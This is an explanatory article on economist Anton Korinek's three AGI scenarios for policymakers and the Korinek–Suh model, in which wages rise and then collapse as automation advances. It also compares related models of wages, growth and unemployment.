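# Anton Korinek's scenario planning for an economic transition to AGI

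## What did Korinek ask policymakers to plan for?

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect economic growth, wages and public policy. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, a four-page article published in December 2023 in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *Finance & Development*, he urged economic policymakers to prepare for three futures instead of relying on one forecast. In the first, AI is an ordinary productivity technology, and the workers it displaces move on to new jobs, as displaced workers have done before. In the other two, AI comes to match people at every kind of work, either within twenty years or within five. The economic model behind the article comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a much longer paper Korinek wrote with Donghyun Suh.

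Korinek spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015, when the technology was improving quickly and he had just become a father, as Cole recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). He now has a direct interest in the subject. In 2025 he joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, as Hendrick reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (2025). By September 2026 he was on leave from the university and heading Anthropic's research on transformative AI. Anthropic sells AI systems and predicts that extremely powerful ones will arrive far sooner than many people think, so it is not neutral about which of his scenarios is likely. The 2023 article predates both ties. In his author's note for it, Korinek listed the Centre for the Governance of AI and two networks of academic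 economists.

### The terms

Economists divide what goes into production into labor, which is the work people do, and capital, which is nearly everything else: machines, buildings, vehicles, and also software and the servers it runs on. Automation means that capital takes over a task a worker used to perform. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Korinek put it at about two-thirds in an interview with Greenberg (2026), *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*

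Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, and the differences affect how Korinek's scenarios should be read. In the 2023 article he defined AGI as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human being can. In the 2024 paper he and Suh dropped the word "intellectual" and required AGI to perform all tasks that humans can. Korinek told Greenberg that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive work and that the rest has some physical part. An AI that met the narrower definition could therefore be unable to do parts of most jobs until capable robots arrived. Yet the AGI scenarios in the 2023 article have AI performing "all human work tasks", which goes beyond the article's own definition and makes more sense with the wider one.

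Scenario planning means working out a response to each of several possible futures before anyone knows which one will happen. Korinek described it in the interview *Anton Korinek* (Sablik, 2025) as having a plan ready in case the more radical AI scenarios come true. Governments can then "activate the right plan" once it becomes clear how far AI has advanced.

### Why not rely on the best forecast?

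Korinek's article starts with disagreement among experts. He noted that the computing power used to train the most advanced AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, and that some leading researchers expected progress to speed up further. He mainly cited Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies today's neural networks. Hinton had earlier believed that machines might take as long as 50 years to become smarter than people. In May 2023 he cut that to a tentative 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Korinek contrasted this with the doubts of other AI researchers, whom he did not name.

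Economists disagree just as widely about what a given advance in AI would do to the economy. In 2023, Korinek and his co-authors predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, later estimated that it would add only 0.07 points a year over a decade, around one-twentieth as much. Korinek told Greenberg that economists make such estimates by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI will affect by the productivity gain on each of them, so two cautious inputs produce a very small result. He objected that the low figure reflected what AI could do at one moment and ignored how fast it was improving.

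Korinek argued that because leading experts disagree so widely, policymakers should make economic plans for several scenarios, just as an investor who doesn't know which asset will do well holds several. He also argued that concrete scenarios make the risks and opportunities tangible enough for people to draw up contingency plans.

The investment analogy is imperfect because a country has only one tax code, while an investor can own shares and bonds at the same time. Korinek's proposal is closer to buying an option. A government spends a modest amount now on analysis and small programs that it could expand, so that it can respond quickly later. The case for doing so holds even if AGI is not the most likely outcome, as long as the chance is not negligible and being unprepared would do significant harm.

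### Two views of human work

The three scenarios are based on the question of whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. The tasks people do can be arranged in a line from the simplest to the most complex. Machines can handle everything up to some point on that line, called the automation frontier, which moves toward the complex end as technology improves.

On one view, there is no limit to the complexity of the problems human brains can solve, so displaced workers can always move to harder work that machines can't yet do. Korinek observed that this matches experience since the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over simple tasks, first mechanical and then also cognitive, and people moved to the more complex ones that remained. Extrapolating from the past two centuries suggests that the same will happen with AI.

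The other view is that the complexity of human work has a limit. Korinek based it on information theory and treated the brain as a computing device that takes in sights, sounds and touch and produces actions, thoughts and emotional responses. On this account, creativity and intuition are also outputs of neural circuits. A physical organ of limited size can do only so much computation, which limits the complexity of anything people do. If machines keep improving, they eventually reach that limit, and people have no harder work to move to.

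Korinek and Suh prefer to measure a task's complexity by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform it, which often differs sharply from how hard the task feels to a person. Adding two numbers takes a basic computer a single operation, while a human brain probably does the equivalent of billions. Walking on two legs over uneven ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a great deal of computation. Jobs therefore need not become vulnerable to automation in order of education or pay.

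Korinek and Suh challenged the usual reply to worries about automation, which is that technology creates new kinds of work. They broke jobs down into what they call atomistic tasks, small units of work that do not change over time. For example, teaching economics involves recalling theories, planning a lecture, producing speech, decoding students' questions and reading their facial expressions. A new occupation combines old units in a new way. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, which consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots existed. If machines can perform every unit, they can also perform any new job made from them. In a lecture transcribed as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek made the broader point that no economic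 law guarantees that technology creates jobs, and that the pattern of the past 200 years was only an empirical regularity.

The argument from the finite brain seems to be a strong reason to think that a ceiling exists. But the scenarios also depend on where the ceiling is and when machines will reach it at a price employers would pay, and the argument does not establish either. Korinek wrote, without giving figures, that by many measures the most advanced AI models were already close to the human brain in computational complexity. He added that AI systems exchange information far faster than people, who have to rely on their senses and on language. Korinek and Suh also pointed out that some tasks may stay with humans for non-computational reasons, because a society may decide that it does not want machines to do them.

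### The three scenarios

The first scenario assumes that there is no limit to how complex human work can be. The other two assume a limit and differ only in how long machines take to reach it.

| Scenario in the 2023 article | What happens | Implied date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| I. Traditional, business as usual | AI raises productivity and automates a range of cognitive tasks; displaced workers find new jobs that are, on average, more productive than their old ones | None |
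| II. Baseline, AGI in 20 years | AI advances gradually until it can perform all human work tasks, which devalues labor | Around the end of 2043 |
| III. Aggressive, AGI in five years | The same as Scenario II, on a shorter timeline | Around the end of 2028 |

The figures of five and twenty years are the two ends of Hinton's range, as Korinek and Suh state. They are not results of the economic model. Hinton had offered the range tentatively, about machines outsmarting people, and had not mentioned the labor market. The figures are best read as round numbers that cover a good part of expert opinion in 2023.

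Korinek estimated that each scenario had a greater than 10 percent chance of coming true, but stressed that he was highly uncertain. This deliberately weak claim is compatible with a 75 percent chance of business as usual or a 75 percent chance of AGI in five years. He did not rank the three scenarios, and calling the twenty-year case the "baseline" did not mean he thought it more likely. The scenarios also don't cover every possibility, since AGI could arrive in ten years or in fifty. The low threshold was enough for his purpose because governments routinely prepare for disasters with a much smaller chance than one in ten.

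He has since restated the scenarios with different dates. In his October 2024 lecture *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, the fast case was AGI within three to five years, and he still gave each scenario more than a 10 percent chance. UVA Darden's *Artificial General Intelligence* records that by April 2025 the ranges were two to five years for the fast case and 10 to 20 for the slow one, and that he called the fast case probably the closest to what the leading AI companies were predicting. Because each range counts from a later starting point, the last date for the fast scenario has moved from the end of 2028 to late 2029 and then to the spring of 2030, while the earliest date has come forward to the spring of 2027. The date for testing the original forecast is still the end of 2028, about two years from now.

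Hinton's own range has shifted similarly. In April 2025 he estimated that superintelligent AI would arrive in 4 to 19 years, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*. The article presents this as a significant acceleration, but two years had passed since his earlier estimate, so the predicted dates had moved about a year later.

In the article's model, output grows at its familiar pace under business as usual and much faster in the two AGI scenarios. Wages rise at first in all three, then plummet as the economy comes close to AGI. Korinek stressed that replacing scarce workers with more plentiful machines causes both the boom in output and the fall in wages. He inferred that it should be possible to design institutions that compensate workers out of the gains.

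### The planning procedure

Korinek's first request was that policymakers stress-test their institutions, much as regulators test whether a bank would survive a given crisis. For each scenario, they would ask whether existing economic and financial policies would still work if it came true. A tax system that draws most of its revenue from wages, for example, would do well under business as usual and badly under the other two scenarios. He listed a wide range of policies that the scenarios would affect, including safety nets, monetary policy, financial regulation and development strategy. Where a policy failed the test, he wanted governments to reform it, either gradually or through new programs, such as a small basic income, that they could scale up if necessary.

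The second part of the procedure is to watch for signs of which scenario is unfolding. Korinek named four kinds of indicator:

- technical benchmarks, which he considered the most direct measure of how well AI performs a wide range of work tasks
- investment in AI, including spending on research, talent and computer chips
- adoption of AI across the economy, which would reveal whether the systems are useful in practice
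- macroeconomic and labor market data, such as productivity statistics

The four indicators are listed roughly in the order in which he would expect them to change. Benchmark scores can jump within months, but productivity statistics reflect a technology only after many firms have learned to use it. As late as September 2026, he told Cole that AI was not yet visible in the big macroeconomic picture. Under the five-year scenario, a government that waited for conclusive labor market data might have very little time left to act. The early indicators are available sooner but are less conclusive, because a high benchmark score may not translate into work that employers will pay for. Korinek set no thresholds for any of the four, so his article leaves open what reading should lead a finance ministry to change its plans. His 2024 lecture added indicators such as the automation of research breakthroughs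 and the revaluation of assets in financial markets, but it also gave no thresholds.

Third, he asked policymakers to assign teams of experts to repeat the exercise and revise the probabilities as evidence came in. He did not specify who should sit on these teams or how often they should report. He has since promoted a version of the exercise at the University of Virginia, where he co-directs the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. The initiative runs scenario planning workshops in which faculty and students from every field consider what AI would mean for their own work. In his April 2025 talk, UVA Darden reports, he asked organizations to suppose that AGI will arrive within two or three years, and to work out what they need to understand better now and how they can prepare.

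### Korinek's caveats

Korinek attached what he called a long list of caveats to the simulated results. The model describes an efficient economy in which workers earn a competitive return, but real economies are messier. Companies take time to reorganize, regulation may hold the technology back, and capital may accumulate slowly, for instance because of bottlenecks in chip supply. Any of these could make AGI spread through the economy more slowly than the technology allows.

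Societies might also choose to keep people in certain roles after machines become able to fill them. Korinek called these "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which could sustain some demand for human labor forever. These obstacles would mostly delay or soften Scenarios II and III, so the simulated timing is better read as what the technology might permit than as a schedule. He described the charts as "an illustration of possibilities rather than as a precise prediction".

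## Why do wages rise and then collapse in the Korinek–Suh model?

In the model, wages depend on how scarce workers are compared with machines. While there is plenty of work that machines can't do, automation makes the economy more productive and wages rise. Once little of that work is left, workers crowd into it and their wages fall to the return on a machine. How soon this happens depends on how fast machines take over tasks and how fast the economy builds machines.

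### How the economy produces

Korinek and Suh write the share of tasks below the automation frontier as Φ (phi). People can do every task, while capital can do only those below the frontier, where one unit of it does exactly as much as one unit of labor. Korinek and Suh leave out the fact that real machines are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so that tasks differ only in which side of the frontier they are on.

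Production requires all the tasks together, and they are gross complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below one. Korinek and Suh set σ to 0.5 in their simulations, so when a task becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to the others, its use falls by only about 5 percent and spending on it rises. Tasks in short supply therefore hold back the whole economy.

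As long as labor is scarce, firms put all their workers on tasks above the frontier and all their capital on tasks below it. Output in this scarce-labor region is

$$Y = A\left[\Phi^{1/\sigma}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\Phi)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *A* is the general level of productivity. Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labor. If the first amount is larger, labor is the scarcer input and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. As the frontier advances, firms spread their machines over more tasks and concentrate their workers on fewer. The two amounts become equal when the automated share reaches

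$$\Phi = \frac{K}{K+L}$$

Beyond this threshold the economy is in the abundant-labor region. The remaining human tasks can no longer usefully absorb every worker, so firms put some of them on tasks that machines also do, where a worker is worth exactly as much as a machine. Competition then gives all workers that same wage, including those who still do human-only tasks. Output becomes

$$Y = A(K+L)$$

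and a unit of labor and a unit of capital both earn *A*. This is what "wage collapse" means in the model: the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital. It does not fall to zero, and nobody becomes unemployed, because the model assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work. Further automation then adds nothing to output unless the economy also accumulates more capital.

Surprisingly, the threshold does not depend on the elasticity σ. If there are nine units of capital for each unit of labor, wages collapse once machines can do 90 percent of tasks, however indispensable the other 10 percent are, because there are more workers than those tasks need. The result relies on every worker being able to do every task, which is a strong assumption when the remaining tasks are by definition the most complex ones.

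### Why automation first helps workers

Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. The productivity effect raises them. When firms hand a task from scarce workers to plentiful machines, output grows, and so does the value of the human work that the extra output still requires. The displacement effect lowers wages because the workers who used to do that task crowd into the remaining tasks. The productivity effect shrinks as the economy approaches the threshold, where machines are no more plentiful per task than people. The displacement effect keeps growing because each group of displaced workers has fewer tasks to move into.

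The figures below, calculated from the paper's equations with *A* = 1, *L* = 1 and σ = 0.5, show how the balance shifts. At these values, output in the scarce-labor region is Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²), and the wage is (Y(1−Φ))².

| Share of tasks automated | Output, K = 1 | Wage, K = 1 | Output, K = 3 | Wage, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.71 | 1.65 |
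| 29% | 1.70 | 1.46 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

With one unit of capital, automating the first quarter of tasks raises output by 0.60, of which 0.44 goes to workers. The wage peaks near 1.46 when machines do about 29 percent of tasks. As automation continues to 50 percent, output keeps growing, but the wage falls back to 1 while the return on capital rises from about 0.24 to 1. The owners of capital receive all the extra output, plus what workers lose.

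Past the threshold, labor earns *A*, the same wage it earns in an economy with no automation, where labor is the only input. The collapse therefore eliminates all the wage gains that came from machines.

With three units of capital instead of one, the wage peaks at 2.25 when 50 percent of tasks are automated, and the collapse is complete only when machines can do 75 percent of tasks. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of machines per worker.

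More capital and stronger complementarity also make the fall steeper. Korinek and Suh plot a case with ten units of capital and an elasticity of 0.2, in which wages climb until machines do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. Korinek showed this case in the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* and stressed that it reflects one set of parameter values. Still, in an economy like this one, the labor market indicators he wants governments to watch could mislead them, because decades of rising wages would be little help in predicting how the next few percentage points of automation would affect wages.

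### The race between automation and capital

So far the capital stock has been fixed. In the full model, a representative household does all the work, owns all the capital, and decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest. Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages saving. The saving funds new machines, which make labor scarcer again and push wages up. The lecture lists general technological progress, automation and capital accumulation as three forces that act on wages. Korinek and Suh hold general productivity constant in their main model, so the path of wages depends on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

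Korinek and Suh prove that the wage must stay between two paths for any household preference for saving within a standard class. On the lower path, capital never grows. On the upper path, capital adjusts instantly to each advance in automation, and wages keep rising as long as there are tasks only people can do. With the paper's published parameters, the wage on the upper path would be nearly ten times its starting level when machines do 90 percent of tasks, but the economy would need about 19 times its initial capital to reach that wage. At full automation, both paths fall to *A*. Saving can therefore postpone the collapse but can't prevent it if machines eventually do everything. Trammell and Korinek (2023) make the same point with a different model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, showing that adding capital no longer raises wages once capital and labor are interchangeable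 at the margin.

If human work has no maximum complexity, full automation never arrives and either side can win the race. Korinek and Suh's Proposition 7 covers the case in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a constant rate. The outcome depends on how this rate compares with the long-run growth of capital, which the authors derive from the return on capital in a nearly automated economy (0.5 a year), the household's impatience (0.04), the rate at which machines wear out (0.10) and its reluctance to let consumption vary over time (2). That gives (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2, or 18 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, there are three cases:

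- Up to 9 percent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so 1 percent gives 2 percent growth and 9 percent gives 18 percent. Capital is plentiful here, and growth is limited by how many tasks it can be used for.
- Between 9 and 18 percent a year, wages still grow forever, but more slowly the faster automation goes. At 12 percent they grow 12 percent a year, and at 15 percent only 6 percent, because accumulation is now the constraint.
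- Above 18 percent a year, capital falls behind for good and wages collapse to *A*.

The printed proposition appears to be mistaken in giving a labor share that approaches one in the middle case, since the proof in the appendix has it approaching zero. The proof must be right, because output in that case grows at 18 percent a year and wages grow more slowly. Workers' pay could therefore rise quickly indefinitely while their share of national income falls toward zero.

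The 18 percent threshold also depends on the household investing 56 percent of output in the long run, whereas replacing worn-out capital takes about 22 percent at the starting point of the simulations. The appendix gives the threshold for any saving rate as the rate times *A*, minus depreciation. In an economy that never saved more than 25 percent of its output, wages would therefore collapse if automation ran faster than 2.5 percent a year. The model's household saves more because returns become so high. If real savers responded less strongly to those returns, or if chip factories and power plants took many years to build, automation much slower than 18 percent a year would be enough to make wages collapse.

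Korinek and Suh word the condition for lasting wage growth differently in two versions of their abstract. The March 2024 version requires the distribution of tasks to have a "sufficiently thick infinite tail", meaning that plenty of very complex work always remains. The version issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research instead requires automation to proceed "sufficiently slowly". The two conditions are closely related. In Proposition 7, the rate of automation is the speed of the frontier multiplied by how quickly tasks thin out as they get more complex, so a thicker tail and a slower frontier both slow automation. The revised wording is easier to connect to policy, since a government could conceivably slow automation but can't change how complex human work is. The abstracts are otherwise the same on wages, including the collapse under full automation and possible declines before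 it.

### The four simulations

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 60.8 percent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. They chose these values so that workers receive 66 percent of income, about what they get today. The published parameters imply an initial wage of about 1.40 and a return on capital of about 0.16. In a collapse, both go to 0.50, so the wage falls by 64 percent and the return on capital roughly triples.

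The size of that fall depends on what machines are assumed to cost. In the model, a unit of capital costs one unit of output, which is less than nine months of the initial wage, and it can fully replace a worker at any automated task. If a machine with those abilities cost several years' pay, the wage would not have to fall nearly as far for workers to compete with it.

With capital held fixed, the economy starts slightly past the peak of the wage curve. Automating one more percentage point of tasks would raise the wage by about 4.4 percent through the productivity effect and lower it by about 5.1 percent through displacement. Wage growth in all four simulations therefore depends on new capital from the first year.

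| Simulation | Path of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year and never reaches zero | Output grows about 2 percent a year, with wages rising roughly in step |
| AGI in 20 years | The share left to people falls in a straight line to zero over 20 years | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth settles at 18 percent a year |
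| AGI in five years | The same, over five years | Wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off sooner |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Wages collapse, then recover from about year nine |

In this calibration, wages are safe in the business-as-usual case because automation proceeds at 1 percent a year, far below the 9 percent at which faster automation starts to hurt them. The labor share declines slightly, but wages grow at about the same pace as in rich countries over the past century.

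Wages collapse in the same way in both AGI cases, but at different speeds. Because the share of tasks left to people declines in a straight line, machines take over about two percentage points of all tasks a year in the slower case and nearly eight in the faster one. Measured as a fraction of the tasks people still do, the pace keeps rising. In the slower case it starts at 5 percent a year and passes 18 percent after a little more than 14 years. In the five-year case it starts at 20 percent. Proposition 7 strictly applies only to constant rates, but the comparison roughly shows why saving can delay the collapse for a while in the slower case and hardly at all in the faster one. If capital stayed at its initial level, the five-year economy would cross the threshold after about 2.7 years. In the simulation it takes about three, so the extra investment delays the crossing only slightly.

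In both simulations, wages hit bottom while there are still tasks that only people can do. A government that waited to respond until AGI, when machines match people at everything, would act after the collapse, and about two years after it in the five-year case.

The 18 percent growth that follows is much less certain than the direction of wages. It depends on the assumption that, once labor is abundant, a machine produces half its own cost every year (*A* = 0.5). If *A* were 0.3, the same formula would give 8 percent. In his lecture, Korinek suggested checking the figure more intuitively by asking how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. Growth of 18 percent a year implies a doubling about every four years.

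The burst of automation scenario, which has no counterpart among the three policy scenarios, shows that a wage collapse need not be permanent. Korinek and Suh suppose that AI automates a large fraction of tasks within a few years but that others stay out of reach, for instance for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year case. But capital then accumulates quickly while the remaining human tasks disappear only slowly, and eventually there are enough machines for labor to become scarce again. If 5 percent of tasks stayed with people, labor would become scarce once there were 19 units of capital for each unit of labor, about four times the initial stock. In the simulation this happens around year nine, and from then on wages rise with further automation and investment. For the first several years, a worker or a finance minister would have trouble telling this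 path from the one that ends in AGI, because wages, output and the return on capital move in much the same way on both.

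## Would wages still collapse under other assumptions?

The main version of the Korinek–Suh model leaves out natural resources and research. Adding one has the opposite effect on wages from adding the other.

### Scarce resources and automated research

Korinek and Suh first add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and give its owners 10 percent of income. Each extra machine has less of the resource to work with and adds less output than the one before. Eventually the return is too low to justify building more machines, and the capital stock stops growing. Automation continues, though, and even if it is slow, it eventually leaves too small a share of tasks for the workforce. Even on the business-as-usual path, wages now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital.

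The wage also falls further, drifting down toward 0.14 instead of settling at 0.5. That is the return at which the household is only just willing to replace worn-out machines. Saving protects workers in the main model, but in this version it hurts them once labor is abundant, because every new machine competes with them for the same minerals.

The dates are hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. If automation proceeds at 1 percent a year from the starting point of the main simulations, machines do only about 70 percent of tasks after 25 years. At that level, labor loses its scarcity only if capital has fallen to about 2.3 units per worker, half the initial 4.6, and it is not clear why savers would let it fall that far. The simulation may assume faster automation than the main business-as-usual run. The proof that labor eventually loses its scarcity does not depend on the dates,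 but this could take much longer than 25 years.

In the second extension, machines take over research as well as production. After the collapse, the wage equals *A*, the general level of productivity, so it rises if automated research raises *A*. In the paper's calibration, the wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50, so *A* would have to grow 2.8-fold to return the wage to its original level. That would take about a century if *A* grew 1 percent a year and 11 years if it grew 10 percent.

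Korinek and Suh show that growth feeds on itself, and output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, once

$$\frac{\Gamma}{(1-\Phi)(1-\theta)} > 1$$

where Γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is the share of production tasks, and θ (theta) measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. If they make no difference (θ = 0), it is enough for the two shares to add up to more than one. If ideas get harder to find, the bar is higher: at θ = −2, machines must do more than three-quarters of both kinds of work. The proof assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so scarce tasks hold the economy back less than they do in the main model. Wages rise without limit along with output, although the labor share still falls.

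Infinite output is unrealistic, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually limit both production and research. They did not build a model with both features, so it is unclear how long such a wage recovery could last.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, studies the growth side in more detail. In its model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the economy reaches a singularity within six years if machines take over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. That would be fast enough to matter for the five-year scenario, but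 wages in that scenario collapse in only about three years, so workers could still go through a period of very low wages first.

### Can technology lower the average wage?

Caselli and Manning are much more optimistic in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019). They show, under assumptions they consider plausible, that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to do in the data. They also find it unlikely that technology would lower the wages of all workers.

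In the simplest case, the supply of capital is perfectly elastic, meaning investors will provide any number of machines at an unchanged return. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, payments to workers and owners of capital add up to total output. Better technology produces more from the same inputs. If owners of capital still receive the same return, the whole gain must go to workers.

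The Korinek–Suh model agrees with this as long as some tasks need people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and with the return on capital held at *R*, the wage is

$$w = \left(\frac{\sqrt{A}-\Phi\sqrt{R}}{1-\Phi}\right)^2$$

This is the upper wage path, on which capital adjusts instantly. At the paper's values (*A* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.14), the wage reaches about 1,130, roughly 800 times its starting level, when machines do 99 percent of tasks. At 100 percent, the formula no longer applies because its denominator is zero, and the actual wage is 0.5.

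Full automation changes the return on capital. Before that point, each extra machine earns less than the last because some tasks can only be done by people, and investment eventually pushes the return back to 0.14. When machines can do everything, each one produces 0.5 a year however many there are, so the return stays at that level no matter how much people save. The premise of an unchanged return therefore fails, and the owners of capital keep the gains.

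The objection is also weaker in practice just short of full automation. At 99 percent automation, wages would reach 800 times their starting level only after the economy had accumulated about 1,900 times its initial capital. Wages could fall while a country was still building up that capital, as they do in the AGI simulations.

A rising average wage would also hide large differences between workers. In the main model, everyone can do every task, but Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can manage. Workers whose limit is below the automation frontier earn only *A*, even while more skilled workers remain scarce. If task complexity has no maximum, pay may rise without limit for a shrinking group at the top while wages collapse for almost everyone else.

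### Another model of wages after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes wages in terms of the amount of computation needed to replicate a worker. The model is separate from Korinek's, but Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, like Korinek, joined Anthropic's economic advisory council in 2025. The model assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the economy's total computing power grows without limit.

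Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, but people may keep some supplementary work because computers are more valuable elsewhere.

In either case, wages have a ceiling. Suppose the computing power needed to replace an accountant could otherwise produce $40,000 of output a year. No employer would then pay the accountant more than $40,000, however rich the economy became. Wages stay positive but stop growing with output, and labor's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, billions of human brains have far more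 computing power than all the world's machines. Labor's share could therefore take a long time to become negligible, unless AI can do people's work with much less computation than a brain uses.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it. If they didn't, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. This doesn't rule out a wage collapse, because the "pre-AGI" economy in the proof has no computing power, and labor is its only input. Past the threshold in the Korinek–Suh model, workers also earn exactly what they would in an economy without automation. The two models agree on this floor, but neither guarantees today's wages, which depend on vehicles, buildings and other equipment. Workers who withdrew to the zone would need some of that equipment and would have to match what AGI-era firms would pay for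 it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if other finite resources limit output, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

The path to AGI depends on whether algorithms or computing power is the limiting factor. If computing power is plentiful, each advance in algorithms immediately leads to automation, and wages can drop suddenly. If computing power is scarce, adoption is gradual and total wages rise throughout, although pay falls at times for people with particular skills.

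Korinek and Suh are less reassuring about scarce computing power. In their model, when AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of tasks, firms at first lack the chips to automate them. As firms add chips, wages fall until people have left those tasks, and only then start to rise. The results differ from Restrepo's because Korinek and Suh include older kinds of capital, whose owners gain as chips replace workers. Restrepo's model has no such owners, so the benefit of cheaper computing goes to workers.

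The models also differ on explosive growth. Restrepo lets AGI do research and finds faster growth but no singularity, because computing power grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Davidson and colleagues instead let the proceeds of growth finance further research. Much therefore depends on how quickly a richer economy can build chip factories and power plants.

### The 2026 scenarios

The Anthropic working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen to the US economy by the start of 2030. Its model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, whose tasks AI can affect, and everyone else, whose work AI does not directly affect. Cognitive occupations include management, professional, sales and office jobs, and employ about 62 percent of workers. Unlike the 2024 model, this one can produce unemployment, because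 people who lose cognitive jobs have to search for new ones, often in the other group.

A scenario specifies how much work AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new human tasks appear. It also specifies how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupations and how quickly growing occupations hire. The table gives the main assumptions and results for 2030, with GDP and wages measured relative to a path without AI.

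| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work that replaces labor | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
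| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the average wage does not collapse, mainly because most work still needs people. AI does 30 percent of the economy's tasks and fully automates 27 percent. The remaining tasks are gross complements to the automated ones, so abundant, cheap cognitive output raises demand for construction workers and electricians, whose wages rise by a third. This is the early, beneficial phase of automation in the Korinek–Suh model. Korinek and colleagues do not go beyond 2030, largely because they leave out rapid advances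 in robotics. If robots took over physical work too, displaced office workers would have far fewer jobs to move into.

The average wage also overstates workers' gains because it covers only people with jobs. Total labor income in the extreme scenario is just 0.5 percent above its path without AI, because the higher average wage goes to far fewer workers. Income from capital is 81 percent higher.

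For cognitive workers, the size of the wage drop depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the one that would give everyone work halves each year. If wages adjusted immediately, as in the 2024 model, the cognitive wage would be 42 percent below its path and cognitive unemployment only 2.6 percent. If wages adjusted very slowly, the cognitive wage would be 2.8 percent above its path, but cognitive unemployment would reach 24 percent. Immediate adjustment brings the 2026 model closest to a wage collapse, with AI doing only about half of cognitive work.

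The average wage depends even more on the supply of capital, which Caselli and Manning's argument also depends on. The main results assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the capital stock by 3 percent. If the capital stock increases by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below its no-AI path. If unlimited capital is available at the old return, it is 30 percent above that path. Even in the substantial scenario, the average wage is 1.6 percent below its no-AI path if capital responds weakly.

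Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because global investors finance computing capacity and companies can build it in a year or two. That is reasonable, but it makes the increase in average wages depend on a judgment about how quickly data centers can expand. If shortages of chips or electricity slowed that expansion, the same advances in AI could leave the average worker worse off.

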